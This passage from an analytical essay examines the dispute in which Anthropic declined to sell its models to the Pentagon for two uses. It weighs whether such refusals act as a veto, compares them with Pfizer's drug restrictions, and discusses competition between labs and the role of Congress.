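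Anthropic's side can argue that it only declined to sell its technology for two uses. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon was entitled to choose other contractors and offered to help it switch. On this view, the refusal was not a veto, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier, and OpenAI reached its agreement the next day. The government also may have been able to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but it chose to designate the company a risk instead.

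However, many separate refusals can have much the same effect as a veto. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its products to keep them out of executions. Other manufacturers had already done the same, and several American states struggled to get drugs for lawful executions. The Pentagon could have a similar problem if every frontier lab adopted Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI says that several other labs generally share its own limits.

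The dispute gives Altman a good argument against a single lab. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon because Anthropic had competitors. If it had been the only frontier lab, Amodei's refusal might have decided whether the United States could build weapons around the best AI. But the dispute is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to be the only lab, because the company tried to restrict two uses of its own model and did not ask the government to stop buying from its rivals.

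It also matters that the decision came from the executive branch and that Congress had not voted on either of Anthropic's limits. Hegseth, a presidential appointee, was enforcing a contract policy he had written himself. Congress could settle much of the argument over surveillance by banning agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, as Amodei has proposed. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would then exclude the practice he objected to, whichever company supplied the model.
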